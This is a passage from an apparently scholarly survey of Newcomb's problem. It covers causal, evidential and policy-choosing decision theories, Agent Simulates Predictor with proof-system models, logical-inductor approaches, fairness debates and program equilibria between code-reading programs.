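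Neal's next step is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor makes one forecast for a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto, and fills everyone's opaque box if most of them would take one box. Everyone knows that the majority is, say, 80%, but not which choice it favours. Someone who considers herself typical, and who starts with even odds, should reason that if she takes one box, the probability that most people would do the same is

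(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore recommends one box. But the boxes are either all full or all empty, so every two-boxer in Toronto leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. Neal concludes that nobody can taunt these two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich.

This is the most persuasive part of Neal's argument, but an evidential theorist can bring the taunt back by comparing people across cities. Suppose the predictor visits many cities, and one-boxers are 80% of the population in half of them and 20% in the rest. Overall, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Schwarz described this disagreement over which people to compare, and the impersonal version doesn't settle it. Under a policy-choosing theory, the answer depends on how many people in the city use the chooser's procedure. If hardly anyone does, the procedure's output can't change the majority,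 and she should take both boxes.

In the standard problem with category prediction, the forecast depends on the chooser's own category, and the causes linking the forecast to her choice are harder to trace. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and ancestry. The predictor is 80% accurate, but the chooser doesn't know whether it uses church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal thinks that if she knew exactly how her choice and the forecast were connected, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible connection, she should take both boxes even without knowing which one is real.

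Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, also uses the method of prediction to argue for a form of CDT. In the example that Neal discusses, the predictor reads a gene that inclines people toward one box or both when they "have not completely solved the problem". The prediction tracks this first inclination, which a chooser may overrule once she has finished reasoning. If a genetic test told her which variant she had, she would take both boxes whatever the result. Pollock concludes that she should take both without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 for it. If the two variants are equally common, a fully informed chooser who takes both boxes averages $501,000.

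Neal agrees with Pollock about what to do, but objects that someone who expects $501,000 from taking both boxes isn't in a Newcomb problem, because she doesn't believe the predictor is likely to be right about her. Pollock also considered a predictor whose evidence includes the chooser's finished deliberation, and said that her choice would then not be voluntary. Neal finds this strange, since whether a choice is voluntary can't depend on whether somebody uses its causes to predict it.

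Ahmed's reply to Pollock also applies to Neal. Before the test, the chooser's decision is a sign of what is in the box, but afterwards it isn't. These are different problems, so she can consistently take one box before the test and both after it. Assuming that only causal facts matter would beg the question against EDT.

This reply is consistent, but it commits Ahmed to the odd conclusion that the chooser should sometimes refuse the test even when it is free, although she knows that either result would make her want both boxes. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate, half the boxes are full, and her decision to take the test is no evidence about her variant. By EDT she expects $900,000 if she takes one box untested, and $501,000 if she takes the test and then both boxes. Neal and Pollock would count this against EDT. Ahmed can accept it, so their arguments will mostly convince people who already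 lean towards CDT.

For a policy-choosing theorist, the right choice under category prediction depends on what the prediction is based on. If the people in the predictor's data reasoned much as the chooser does, her procedure has in effect already produced some of that data, and she has a reason to take one box. If the predictor relies on height and birthplace, the connection between her choice and the prediction is more like the one in the lesion case, and she should take both. It is hard to say how similar two people's reasoning has to be for the first case to apply.

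### What the predictor knows that the chooser doesn't

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, asks how much the predictor knows about the chooser that she doesn't know herself. He separates the part of her that forms beliefs from the part that decides, so that she can be uncertain about what she will do. She thinks the predictor started from the same prior beliefs as she did and has all her data, and perhaps more. It calculates a probability *f* that she will take one box and fills the opaque box with probability *f*.

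Let *p* be her own probability that she will take one box, and let *V* be the variance of *f* as she sees it, which measures how far she expects the extra data to move the predictor away from *p*. Hoang shows that her probability of a full box is

- *p* + *V*/*p* if she takes one box,
- *p* − *V*/(1 − *p*) if she takes both.

The difference is *V*/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Taking one box has the higher expected payoff if this difference is greater than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 1/1000 here.

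If the predictor has only the data she has, *V* is zero and she should take both boxes. This can happen even with a very accurate predictor. Suppose she is 99% sure that she will take one box, and the predictor, knowing no more than she does, fills the box with probability 0.99. The predictor will be right about 98% of the time, but her choice gives her no evidence about the box, because the forecast uses only data she already has. If she instead thinks the predictor is nearly certain one way or the other, the difference is close to 1 and she should take one box. A little extra data is enough to reach the threshold. If she is undecided, with *p* at 0.5, the predictor only has to forecast 48.4% or 51.6% instead of 50%.

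Hoang ranks acts by expected payoff given the act, as evidential decision theory (EDT) does. His result therefore shows when an evidential chooser should take both boxes. A causal theorist can accept all the mathematics and still take both boxes every time. Hoang leaves open what happens when the chooser and the predictor each have data the other lacks.

His chooser also has no limits on computation. Hoang notes that a bounded chooser may be unable to tell what her own procedure will output until she has run it. A predictor with no extra data but more time might therefore still know more about her choice than she does.

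### Whether the problem hides two games

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take one box and asked, "why fight a God-like being?"

Wolpert and Benford treat the chooser and the predictor as each controlling part of the joint probability distribution over choices and forecasts. A chooser they call Fearful assumes that she controls only how likely she is to make each choice, while the predictor controls how the forecast depends on that choice, so she should take one box if the predictor is perfect. Another chooser, Realist, assumes that the predictor controls how likely each forecast is, while she can choose with any probabilities she likes, independently of the forecast, so she should take both boxes.

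The arguments for taking one box and for taking both can't both be right about the same situation. Suppose the chooser has some chance of making either choice, and the predictor is right with probability *a* > 1/2 whichever she makes. Her choice could be independent of the forecast only if *a*² = (1 − *a*)², which is impossible. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question has no answer until someone specifies the game, and that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant.

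Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's skill. A causal theorist doesn't have to make Realist's assumption. She can agree that choices and forecasts are correlated and deny only that her choice affects the forecast. The objection is good because two-boxers need the concept of causation to state their view, and Wolpert and Benford deliberately avoid it. The claim about accuracy is also too strong. Above 1/2, accuracy doesn't affect whether the two games conflict, but in Fearful's own game she should take both boxes if it is below 0.5005.

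### Simulation, and the chance of being the copy

Neal thinks that only a simulation could reach an accuracy like 0.9999, because someone's choice may depend on whether she recalls a particular memory while deliberating, or on whether her pencil breaks. To allow for this, the predictor would have to measure her brain in great detail and simulate both her thoughts and the room she is sitting in. Scott Aaronson calls Newcomb's problem "you-complete", by analogy with the complete problems of complexity theory, which are as hard as any problem in their class. The idea is that predicting this one choice perfectly may be as hard as predicting everything about her, which would require a copy of her.

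Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, and nobody knows whether a cruder one would make the same choices. Neal thinks that, for some people, it would often choose differently. A program on an ordinary computer is much easier to copy exactly, and the predictor may not need a copy if it can prove what the program will do.

Lewis had suggested a replica as the ideal predictor, but Neal notes that he and several others overlooked a consequence. If the copy has the same thoughts and experiences as the chooser, she can't tell whether she is the chooser or the copy. The copy makes its choice before the predictor fills the boxes, and that choice determines what goes into the opaque one. These are the effects of taking one box instead of both on what the real chooser receives:

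| If she is | Effect of taking one box instead of both |
|---|---|
| The real chooser | Loses $1,000 |
| The copy | Gains $1,000,000 for the real chooser |

If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, the expected gain from taking one box is

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, without assuming that anyone can affect the past. The gain under CDT doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. Under EDT the gain is $999,000 × R, which is about twice the CDT gain when R is close to 1, because one version's choice is then evidence that the other will choose the same.

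Neal's argument assumes that the copy is conscious. If it isn't, the person choosing can tell from having experiences that she is the real chooser, and Neal would treat the case like category prediction and take both boxes. CDT's recommendation therefore depends on whether the copy is conscious, which is disputed. EDT and the policy-choosing theories give the same recommendation either way. For EDT, an unconscious copy that reasons as she does is equally good evidence of her choice. For the policy-choosing theories, it still runs the same procedure as she does.

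He also assumes that she is equally likely to be the chooser or the copy, but the argument works with a much smaller chance of being the copy. If *c* is her probability of being the copy, taking one box is better when *c* × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − *c*) × $1,000, that is, when *c* is above 1/1001.

*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) discusses two rules for reasoning about who one is. Both support an equal chance that she is the chooser or the copy if she knows there is exactly one copy. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random member of some class of observers, here the chooser and the copy. Under the self-indication assumption, she also treats her own existence as evidence that there are many observers. The two rules give different answers only if she isn't sure that the predictor makes a copy. If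 she thinks there is a 50% chance that it does, her probability of being the copy is 1/4 under self-sampling alone and 1/3 if she adds self-indication.

Both are far above 1/1001, which is a problem for Neal's advice about category prediction. If she thinks there is more than about a 0.2% chance that the predictor is running a conscious copy of her, CDT recommends taking one box under either rule, even if she is nearly sure that it uses statistics. Neal sets this uncertainty aside. With present technology she can reasonably put the chance below 0.2%, but his advice to take both boxes holds only if she is very confident that nobody is simulating her.

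The other assumption is that the copy cares what the real chooser gets. If it didn't, it would have nothing to gain either way, so by CDT a chooser who might be the copy should decide as if she were the real chooser and take both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, and perhaps incoherent, because a person changes from minute to minute, and a copy that didn't care about the real chooser would have as little reason to care about its own future self. Again, very little concern is enough: if she is equally likely to be the copy or the real chooser, the copy only has to value a dollar for the real chooser at more than a tenth of a cent of its own. This assumption is in some tension with Neal's conditions, which say that choosers care only about their own money and not about what other participants receive. The argument works only if the copy counts as the same person as the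 real chooser for this purpose, rather than as another participant.

*A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) reaches nearly the same threshold without any copies. The chooser assigns some probability to the predictor being able to see her choice and then change what is in the box. She should take one box if this probability is at least $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.001. The predictor knows the probability she assigns, so it can work out what she will do and is always right. If the probability is below 0.001, she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Her choice depends only on this probability, so the predictor's forecasting record is irrelevant.

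In the standard problem, nobody can change the boxes after the prediction, so Weber has solved a different problem, in which the predictor might cheat. But this explains why some people who accept CDT might still hesitate to take both boxes. Believing there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the box's contents aren't settled is enough to justify taking only one box.

### When to take both boxes under each theory

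With these prizes, under all three kinds of theory, the chooser should take both boxes if taking only one would raise the probability of a full box by less than one in a thousand. This figure changes slightly if she might be the copy. The theories differ in which changes in probability count. CDT counts only those her act might cause, EDT counts any that her act is evidence for, and a policy-choosing theory counts those that a different output of her procedure would have made to the forecast.

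| How the predictor works | CDT | EDT | Policy-choosing theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics, and she can infer the forecast | Both | Both | Both, unless the people in the statistics reason as she does |
| Statistics, and she can't infer the forecast | Both | One | One if the people in the statistics reason as she does; otherwise both |
| A simulation that isn't conscious | Both | One | One |
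| A conscious copy that cares about the real chooser, and she may be the copy | One | One | One |

The table assumes that she can't compute the simulation's result for herself; if she could, EDT would recommend taking both.

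## When the chooser can compute the prediction

A chooser who can compute the forecast knows what is in the opaque box before she acts, but this knowledge can leave her poorer. The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which a chooser powerful enough to compute the forecast leaves with $1,000, while a simpler one leaves with $1,000,000.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

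Drescher's version, which goes by the name Agent Simulates Predictor, has two premises. The predictor doesn't run the chooser's program, but it knows which decision theory she follows and how much computing power she has. The chooser follows updateless decision theory, one of the policy-choosing theories, and can run the predictor's whole program. For example, the predictor might have a thousand steps and the chooser a million. The rest follows from these premises:

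1. The chooser runs the predictor's program and obtains the forecast.
2. She has now deduced the forecast, so it has probability 1 whichever act she considers. She no longer treats it as depending on the output of her own procedure.
3. With the forecast fixed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. This is true for either forecast, so she takes both.
4. The predictor can't simulate her, but it can follow this reasoning, because the conclusion is the same for either forecast. It deduces that she will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty.
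5. Her simulation shows her this forecast. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A one-line program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, because the predictor can see what the program will do and fills the box. A follower of updateless decision theory with only a hundred steps of computation can't run the predictor, so she still treats the forecast as depending on her procedure and takes one box. If the predictor can work this out, it fills the box for her too.

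The story is consistent, even though the chooser treats the forecast as independent of her act and the two always match. The predictor is right throughout, and her simulation correctly shows it forecasting two-boxing. If there is a mistake, it is in step 2, where she stops treating the forecast as depending on her procedure.

CDT and EDT also recommend taking both boxes here, but the problem is especially awkward for policy-choosing theories, because their supporters promote them as the theories whose followers get the million.

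A large enough advantage in computing power always helps in Hibbard's prediction game, but here it costs the chooser $999,000. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a bargaining example in which the better predictor also gets the smaller share. The extra power hurts the chooser only because the predictor can foresee how she will use it. A program that has a million steps available but takes one box without using them still gets the $1 million.

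As with transparent boxes, her policy must specify a response to each forecast, and the best policy is nearly always to take one box whatever the forecast is. The only policy that could do better is to do the opposite of the forecast. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability *y* for a chooser with that policy, she averages *y* × $1,001,000, which is more than $1,000,000 only if *y* is above 1000/1001. So if she compared whole policies before computing anything, she would choose to take one box. Drescher's chooser gets only $1,000 because she compares her options after computing the forecast.

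### Two proof systems

Drescher's argument is informal, and it isn't obvious that a weak predictor could prove what a stronger chooser will do. Vladimir Slepnev published a formal model of the problem in 2011. A later model has a case very close to Slepnev's, in which the chooser fails, and adds one in which the chooser succeeds.

The model uses two standard systems of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) for the whole numbers and ZFC for set theory. ZFC is stronger, and it proves that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about whole numbers is true. PA can't prove this about itself or about ZFC.

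One party has the axioms of ZFC, which are stronger than those of PA, but can search only through proofs up to some length *N*. The other has only PA, but can search through proofs of any length by using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program ever stops. Because each party is stronger in one respect, each can know something about what the other will do.

The chooser goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. For each payoff, she looks for a proof that one of her acts leads to it. As soon as she finds a proof, she performs that act. If she never finds one, she takes both boxes. The predictor looks for a proof that she takes one box or a proof that she takes both. It fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that she takes one box, and leaves it empty if it finds a proof that she takes both or finds no proof.

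Both cases depend on a lemma. Suppose a program always outputs 1 or 2, and ZFC has a short proof that it stops within *N* steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that

the program outputs 1 if and only if PA proves that it outputs 1.

"Short" here means a length that grows roughly with the logarithm of *N*. If PA proves that the program outputs 1, then the program does output 1, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if the program outputs 1, its run is finite, so a step-by-step record of the run can be turned into a PA proof that it outputs 1.

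**The chooser trusts the predictor.** The chooser succeeds when she has ZFC and a limited search, and the predictor has PA and the oracle. The lemma applies to her own program, so ZFC proves that she takes one box if and only if PA proves that she does. The box is therefore full if and only if she takes one box. She can then prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000.

She must also not find a misleading proof first. Suppose ZFC proved that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. She would find this proof and take both boxes, and ZFC could prove that she does by tracing her program. But ZFC also proves that two-boxing pays $1,000, so it would be inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists, and the same reasoning rules out proofs of the other false claims. So the first proof she finds shows that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. She takes one box, PA proves that she does,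 and the predictor fills it.

**The chooser simulates the predictor.** Now swap the two systems, so that the chooser has PA and the oracle while the predictor has ZFC and a limited search. The lemma now applies to the predictor's program, and the predictor can reason as follows:

- Suppose I fill the box. Then PA proves that I do, so the chooser can prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. This is the first payoff on her list, so she takes both.
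- Suppose I leave it empty. Then PA proves that I do, so she can prove that two-boxing pays $1,000. She finds no proof of anything better, so she takes both.

All of this has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor proves that she takes both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and she gets $1,000.

| | Chooser trusts predictor | Chooser simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser's system | ZFC, limited search | PA, unlimited search |
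| Predictor's system | PA, unlimited search | ZFC, limited search |
| Program the lemma applies to | The chooser's | The predictor's |
| What she can prove before choosing | The box is full if and only if she takes one | The box is empty |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The difference depends on whether the lemma covers the chooser's program or the predictor's. If it covers her own program, the chooser can prove that the forecast will match her choice without knowing what the forecast is. If it covers the predictor's program, she can prove what the forecast is, but not that it would have been different if she had chosen differently.

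### Proof length, and whether she is right to take both

PA's proof in the lemma may be longer than the number of steps suggests. The obvious proof describes the program's entire memory after each of *N* steps, and each description may take about *N* symbols, so the whole proof may take about *N*² symbols. This doesn't matter with an oracle, but in a finite version, where both sides have limits, the PA side must be able to search through proofs of this length. The length very likely still grows as some fixed power of *N*, so the result should still hold.

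*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* avoids counting proof lengths by making both searches infinite. The ZFC side uses an ordinary halting oracle. The other side searches for proofs in PA plus every true statement of the form "every whole number has this property", where a program can check the property for each number in finite time. One such statement is that PA never proves a contradiction. This search needs a more powerful, second-level oracle. The lemma still holds for the statements the two parties need, and both cases have the same results as before. The proof is cleaner, but the chooser still takes both boxes and gets $1,000 when she simulates the predictor.

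The chooser who uses PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so she can't rule out that the predictor will find a "proof" that she takes one box when she really takes both. One could argue that she is therefore right to take both boxes. Still, it is worrying that she can prove one-boxing would pay $0 and can't prove that it would pay $1,000,000, even though a chooser who predictably took one box would get the million.

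Her lack of trust can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose we give her sound axioms strong enough to prove that ZFC is sound, and let her keep her unlimited search. There are three things the predictor might have done:

- If it had proved that she takes both boxes, she could now prove this too. It would then follow trivially that she gets $1,001,000 if she takes one box, because a conditional statement with a false first half counts as true. She would find this proof and take one box, so the predictor would have proved something false.
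- If it had proved that she takes one box, she would work out that the box is full and take both. Again, the predictor would have proved something false.
- If it had proved neither, it would have left the box empty. She would find this out and take both.

Only the last is possible if ZFC is sound, so she gets $1,000 again. She can now prove that the predictor never makes a false forecast, but this doesn't earn her any more money. She loses the million because she computes the forecast before she chooses. The most natural repairs therefore have her decide earlier.

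### Choosing a policy early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) proposed that the agent choose a policy after very little computation, then use the rest of her computation to carry it out. His agents use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which simple programs trade on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices become more reliable as the market runs longer.

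Suppose the chooser can run her inductor to stage *n*, while the predictor can run one only to an earlier stage *g*(*n*). The chooser first pauses at a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*), which might be the natural logarithm of *n* (about 14 when *n* is a million). She uses the rough probabilities available there to choose a policy, a program that takes her later probabilities and outputs an act. Then she runs the inductor to stage *n* and performs the act the policy outputs.

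If *f*(*n*) is far enough below *g*(*n*), the predictor can repeat the computation the chooser used to pick her policy. At that early stage, she doesn't know the forecast but can expect it to depend on her policy. She therefore picks a policy of one-boxing, and the predictor fills the box.

The chooser's best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, she can take both boxes almost 5% of the time and average nearly $1,000,050. If the amount it puts in is proportional to that probability, each percentage point of two-boxing costs her $10,000 and gains her $10, so she should always take one box.

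Demski called his method a dirty hack because it gives no principle for choosing *f*. If *f*(*n*) is too large, the chooser already knows the forecast when she chooses her policy, and if it is too small, her probabilities are still nearly worthless at that point. His results show only what happens as *n* grows, and a slower-growing *f* also makes her take longer to reach sensible policies. *Predictable Exploration* likewise aims to have the agent make each decision at the earliest stage where it sensibly can, but leaves unclear what "sensibly" should mean.

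The comments under Demski's proposal include two attempts to avoid this trade-off. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like this one at the beginning and decide immediately. Demski replied that the agent's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognize them. Richard Ngo suggested using an earlier stage to decide how the early stage should choose. Martín Soto answered that adding earlier stages gives more protection against learning the forecast too soon, but also gives more influence to very poor early beliefs. He argued that nobody can say in general which information an agent should ignore without already knowing a great deal about the problems she will face. I think Soto is right about the general problem, but an agent who expects mostly familiar problems might still find a stage that works well.

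Choosing early is harder for agents that act only on proofs. Suppose the predictor's system is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the chooser reasons in PA with much more time. If she stopped very early, she could prove that one-boxing would leave a short proof for the predictor to find, and she would get the million. But she would like to keep thinking when that is useful. To decide whether to stop, she would have to recognize that it was still early enough for the predictor to prove what she does, and she would have to have reasoned long enough to prove that the predictor makes no mistakes. Limits on what a system can prove about its own proofs make it very unlikely that she could do both at once. A logical inductor has a better chance, because it can learn to trust a stronger system without proving that system sound.

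Demski also thought that early policy selection fails in the Troll Bridge problem, whatever growing function he used for *f*. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying put. If she crosses as a random experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and she gets 0. Suppose she had a proof that crossing yields 0. She would then cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if it is provable that crossing yields 0, crossing yields 0. By Löb's theorem, she can prove that crossing yields 0, so she stays put even though a deliberate crossing would be safe.

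Demski hadn't checked this proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested working through what happens if a trader who wants to cross starts with 90% of the market's money. Demski expected that trader to lose its money as soon as the inductor proved that crossing was bad, but agreed that the argument needed more careful checking.

### Committing before finishing the simulation

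In Alex Mennen's approach, the chooser commits to one-boxing before she finishes simulating the predictor, and she can complete the simulation afterwards. The predictor has to run her program only up to the commitment, and can then prove that she will take one box whatever she computes later.

Committing early works in the basic problem, but the rules can make it much harder. Suppose the chooser gets nothing unless she prints a complete simulation of the predictor before she says "one box" or "two boxes". Until she has the simulation, she can't prove that any complete output is worth more than $0, so she has no obvious reason to commit. Mennen proposes splitting the output into parts and choosing the final words before computing the rest. The algorithm would then need some way to find useful splits. The chooser might also need to prove that she will print the correct simulation, which is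 hard for an agent to prove about herself. She could leave the simulation to a simpler subroutine whose behaviour is easier to prove.

The harder variant encrypts the rules of the problem and uses the simulation as the key. The chooser doesn't know that there are any boxes until she has computed the prediction, so she can't commit to one-boxing beforehand. Mennen suggested that, after decrypting the rules, she might avoid using the simulation as information about the predictor. The predictor could then assume that she decrypts the rules correctly, and simulate only what she does afterwards. But this requires a principle for deciding which of her own deductions to ignore, and Mennen didn't have one.

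An agent might do better here by choosing a policy early, because the policy can specify what to do once the rules become clear. But she would have to choose it when she knew very little, and her beliefs at that point would have to cover problems as strange as this one.

### Learning which model of the environment is right

Asymptotic decision theory, another approach based on logical inductors, has the agent compare whole strategies instead of single acts. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* first describes how a simpler learner fails when it faces the problem repeatedly. This learner estimates the payoff of each act and occasionally picks one at random. The predictor is too weak to foresee these random choices, so two-boxing always seems to add $1,000. The learner two-boxes more and more often, until it gets only $1,000 each round.

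An agent following asymptotic decision theory has a finite list of models of its environment. Each model is a function that takes a strategy and returns a payoff. The agent puts its own strategy into each model and rejects any model whose results don't match the payoffs it receives. Of the remaining models, it picks the one whose best strategy has the highest payoff, and follows that strategy.

In the correct model of Drescher's problem, the agent's strategy affects both the choice and the forecast. The model returns $1,000,000 for "always take one box" and $1,000 for "always take both", so an agent that learns to use it takes one box. The agent doesn't need random experiments, so the predictor's failure to foresee them can't mislead it.

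One serious limit of the theory is that the list of models must be finite. Suppose a button always gives the agent an electric shock, but each model on an infinite list predicts that the shocks will stop after some number of presses. However many shocks the agent has had, some model still predicts that the next press will bring a reward, so an optimistic agent keeps pressing forever. The theory also optimizes each choice separately, so it doesn't naturally handle plans made of several choices.

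The theory's mathematical support is also weaker than it first appeared. The original paper stated a theorem that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list, but the theorem has an explicit counterexample. The improved writeup offers a more limited conjecture, that an agent does well if all its models satisfy a condition called regret-freedom. Its author tried and failed both to prove and to refute the conjecture, and suspected that it was false. The theory gives the right answer in Drescher's problem, but it has no general guarantee of choosing well elsewhere.

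### Whether the problem is fair

If Agent Simulates Predictor is an unfair problem, a decision theory's failure on it may be only weak evidence against the theory. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Chris Leong doubts that it meets Yudkowsky and Soares's standard that the payoff must not depend on how an agent reaches its decision. The predictor can reliably forecast only programs below a certain level of complexity, so two programs that both take one box may get different payoffs. A one-line program will get the $1 million, but a program that first runs a million steps of obscure calculation may get nothing.

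This objection is correct about complicated one-boxers, but not about Drescher's chooser. The predictor forecasts her act correctly because the reasoning that leads her to take both boxes is simple. She loses the million because she takes both boxes, and her complexity matters only because it lets her compute the forecast.

In one defence of the problem, the predictor meets the chooser many times and learns from her earlier choices. If she regularly takes one box, the predictor eventually forecasts one-boxing, whatever her source code looks like, so her long-run payoffs depend only on her policy. But this assumes that the predictor can learn. A predictor could be a single line of code that always forecasts two-boxing. It would be right about everyone who takes both boxes, but no chooser could get it to fill the box, so she might as well take both. The predictor in Drescher's problem therefore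 has to be weak enough for the chooser to simulate but strong enough to respond to her policy.

Other critics object to source-code access in general. In *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, the LessWrong writer jaek (2019) doubted that a problem can be fair if others have an agent's code or copies of her, and argued that Newcomb's problem punishes rational agents. A commenter there reports a related argument by the philosopher James Joyce. In his view, followers of EDT choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while followers of CDT choose between $0 and $1,000. Because their situations differ, he thinks comparing their winnings is no more informative than comparing people who started with different amounts of money.

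Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that agents will probably use source code to reason about each other fairly soon, even if this only means people deciding which programs to run. Calling such cases unfair would then be of little use to an agent that faces them. By the end of the essay, jaek had partly accepted this, realizing that an AI system, unlike a person, could reasonably suspect that its creator was running copies of it. Vaniver's reply is a good reason to build agents that handle these problems well, but it doesn't answer Joyce's question of which act is rational once the boxes are in place.

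Defining fairness by acts alone is also hard. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes the Evil problem, in which a predictor works out which of two boxes a particular decision theory would choose and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny and worth $10 to the agent. Anyone who takes a given box gets the same payoff, so the problem is fair by this definition. Yet followers of the targeted theory get at most $10, while followers of other theories can work out where the $1,000 is and take it.

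The regret-freedom condition is meant to rule this out. In a regret-free environment, the agent never does worse by optimizing for that environment than by optimizing for a different one. The original Evil problem fails the condition, but a version in which the predictor penalizes the chooser whatever theory she follows passes it. The condition is still too weak for general use, because it allows environments that systematically punish some other decision theory.

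### Discounting and the first forecast

Even if the problem is fair, two-boxing might reflect the chooser's values rather than a flaw in how she decides. Vanessa Kosoy and Demski debated this in the comments on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). They considered a chooser who meets the predictor repeatedly and steeply discounts money from later rounds.

Suppose the predictor forecasts that the chooser will do whatever she did last time. Taking one box costs her $1,000 now and puts $1,000,000 in the next round's box. If she values a dollar in the next round at *d* dollars now, one-boxing is worth it when *d* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so *d* must be above 0.001. If *d* is lower, she takes both boxes. Kosoy thought she would be right to do so, because she values $1,000 now more than $1,000,000 in the next round, and any strategy that included one-boxing would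 be worth less to her.

Demski agreed about cases like this, where the first forecast is random or fixed, but objected that Drescher's predictor could be right from the start. Suppose both parties have time to think before the first round and each can read the other's code. A chooser who would predictably take one box gets $1,000,000 in the first round, while one who takes both gets $1,000. The one-boxer does better immediately, so discounting can't justify two-boxing, however impatient the chooser is. The same difficulty arises if this is the last such problem she will ever face. She has no future rounds to protect, but the predictor can still foresee that she will take both.

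Kosoy doubted that a much weaker predictor could be reliable on the first round, because the chooser could compute its forecast and do the opposite. Demski answered that the chooser could do this but has no motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. Kosoy also asked how the chooser would know that the first forecast was reliable. If she had learned this by meeting many predictors, she would also have learned that one-boxing leads to a full box. Demski replied that the chooser could practise on smaller versions of the problem while deliberating. She might then discover that it is better to decide early, while the predictor can still follow her reasoning, but she might discover this too late.

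I think Demski's argument is stronger for the problem as Drescher stated it, because the predictor's forecast there doesn't depend on earlier rounds. But Kosoy asks how the chooser could know this, which is a serious question for any agent that has to learn about predictors from experience.

Kosoy found the idea of an early decision fairly reasonable and described how an agent could learn it. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the chooser's current state and tries to simulate her. It succeeds if she runs only programs that it has enough computing power to follow. Otherwise it may make a mistake, such as predicting two-boxing by default. Over many rounds, she can learn that the box is full whenever she avoids programs the predictor can't follow and takes one box. If she values future rounds enough to learn this, she ends up one-boxing and gets the million without simulating the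 predictor, though she still has enough computing power to do so.

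## Programs that read each other: prediction by proof and by simulation

Newcomb's predictor fills the opaque box if it predicts that the chooser will take only that box. A player in the prisoner's dilemma could use a similar rule and cooperate if it predicts that the other player will cooperate. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, this player has its own payoffs, and the other player may be predicting its choice too. If both players are programs that can read each other's code, each is both a chooser and a predictor.

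Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way to analyse such games in 2004. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program. The program receives the other program's source code as input and outputs an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would get more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same. If *U*(*p*, *q*) is a player's payoff from submitting *p* against *q*, her program *p*\* must satisfy

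*U*(*p*\*, *q*\*) ≥ *U*(*p*, *q*\*) for every program *p*,

and the same must hold for the other player. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, allow only programs that always halt when they meet each other, because otherwise some pairs would have no outcome.

The examples below use these payoffs:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
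|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 each | First gets 0, second gets 5 |
| First player defects | First gets 5, second gets 0 | 1 each |

Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, since neither player gains by cooperating with a program that ignores its input. But there are also program equilibria in which both players cooperate, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma played once.

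### Programs that recognize their own copies

Tennenholtz's example is a program that compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who switches to a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

A program can predict what a copy of itself will do without running it. Two identical deterministic programs with identical inputs give the same output, so if one cooperates, the other does too. This avoids the endless regress that occurs when two programs simulate each other. It is the simplest case of the psychological twins that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss.

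The program's weakness is that it compares only the text of the code. If one player adds a comment or renames a variable, the two programs no longer match and both defect, although nothing important about either has changed. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of two communities that independently write slightly different versions of the program. Members of each community would cooperate with one another and defect against members of the other. A predictor that worked like this would leave the box empty for most one-boxers, because their code wouldn't match the version it was checking for. It would also fail Yudkowsky and Soares's test of fairness, since a chooser's payoff would depend on how her code was worded.

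### Defecting unless there is a proof of cooperation

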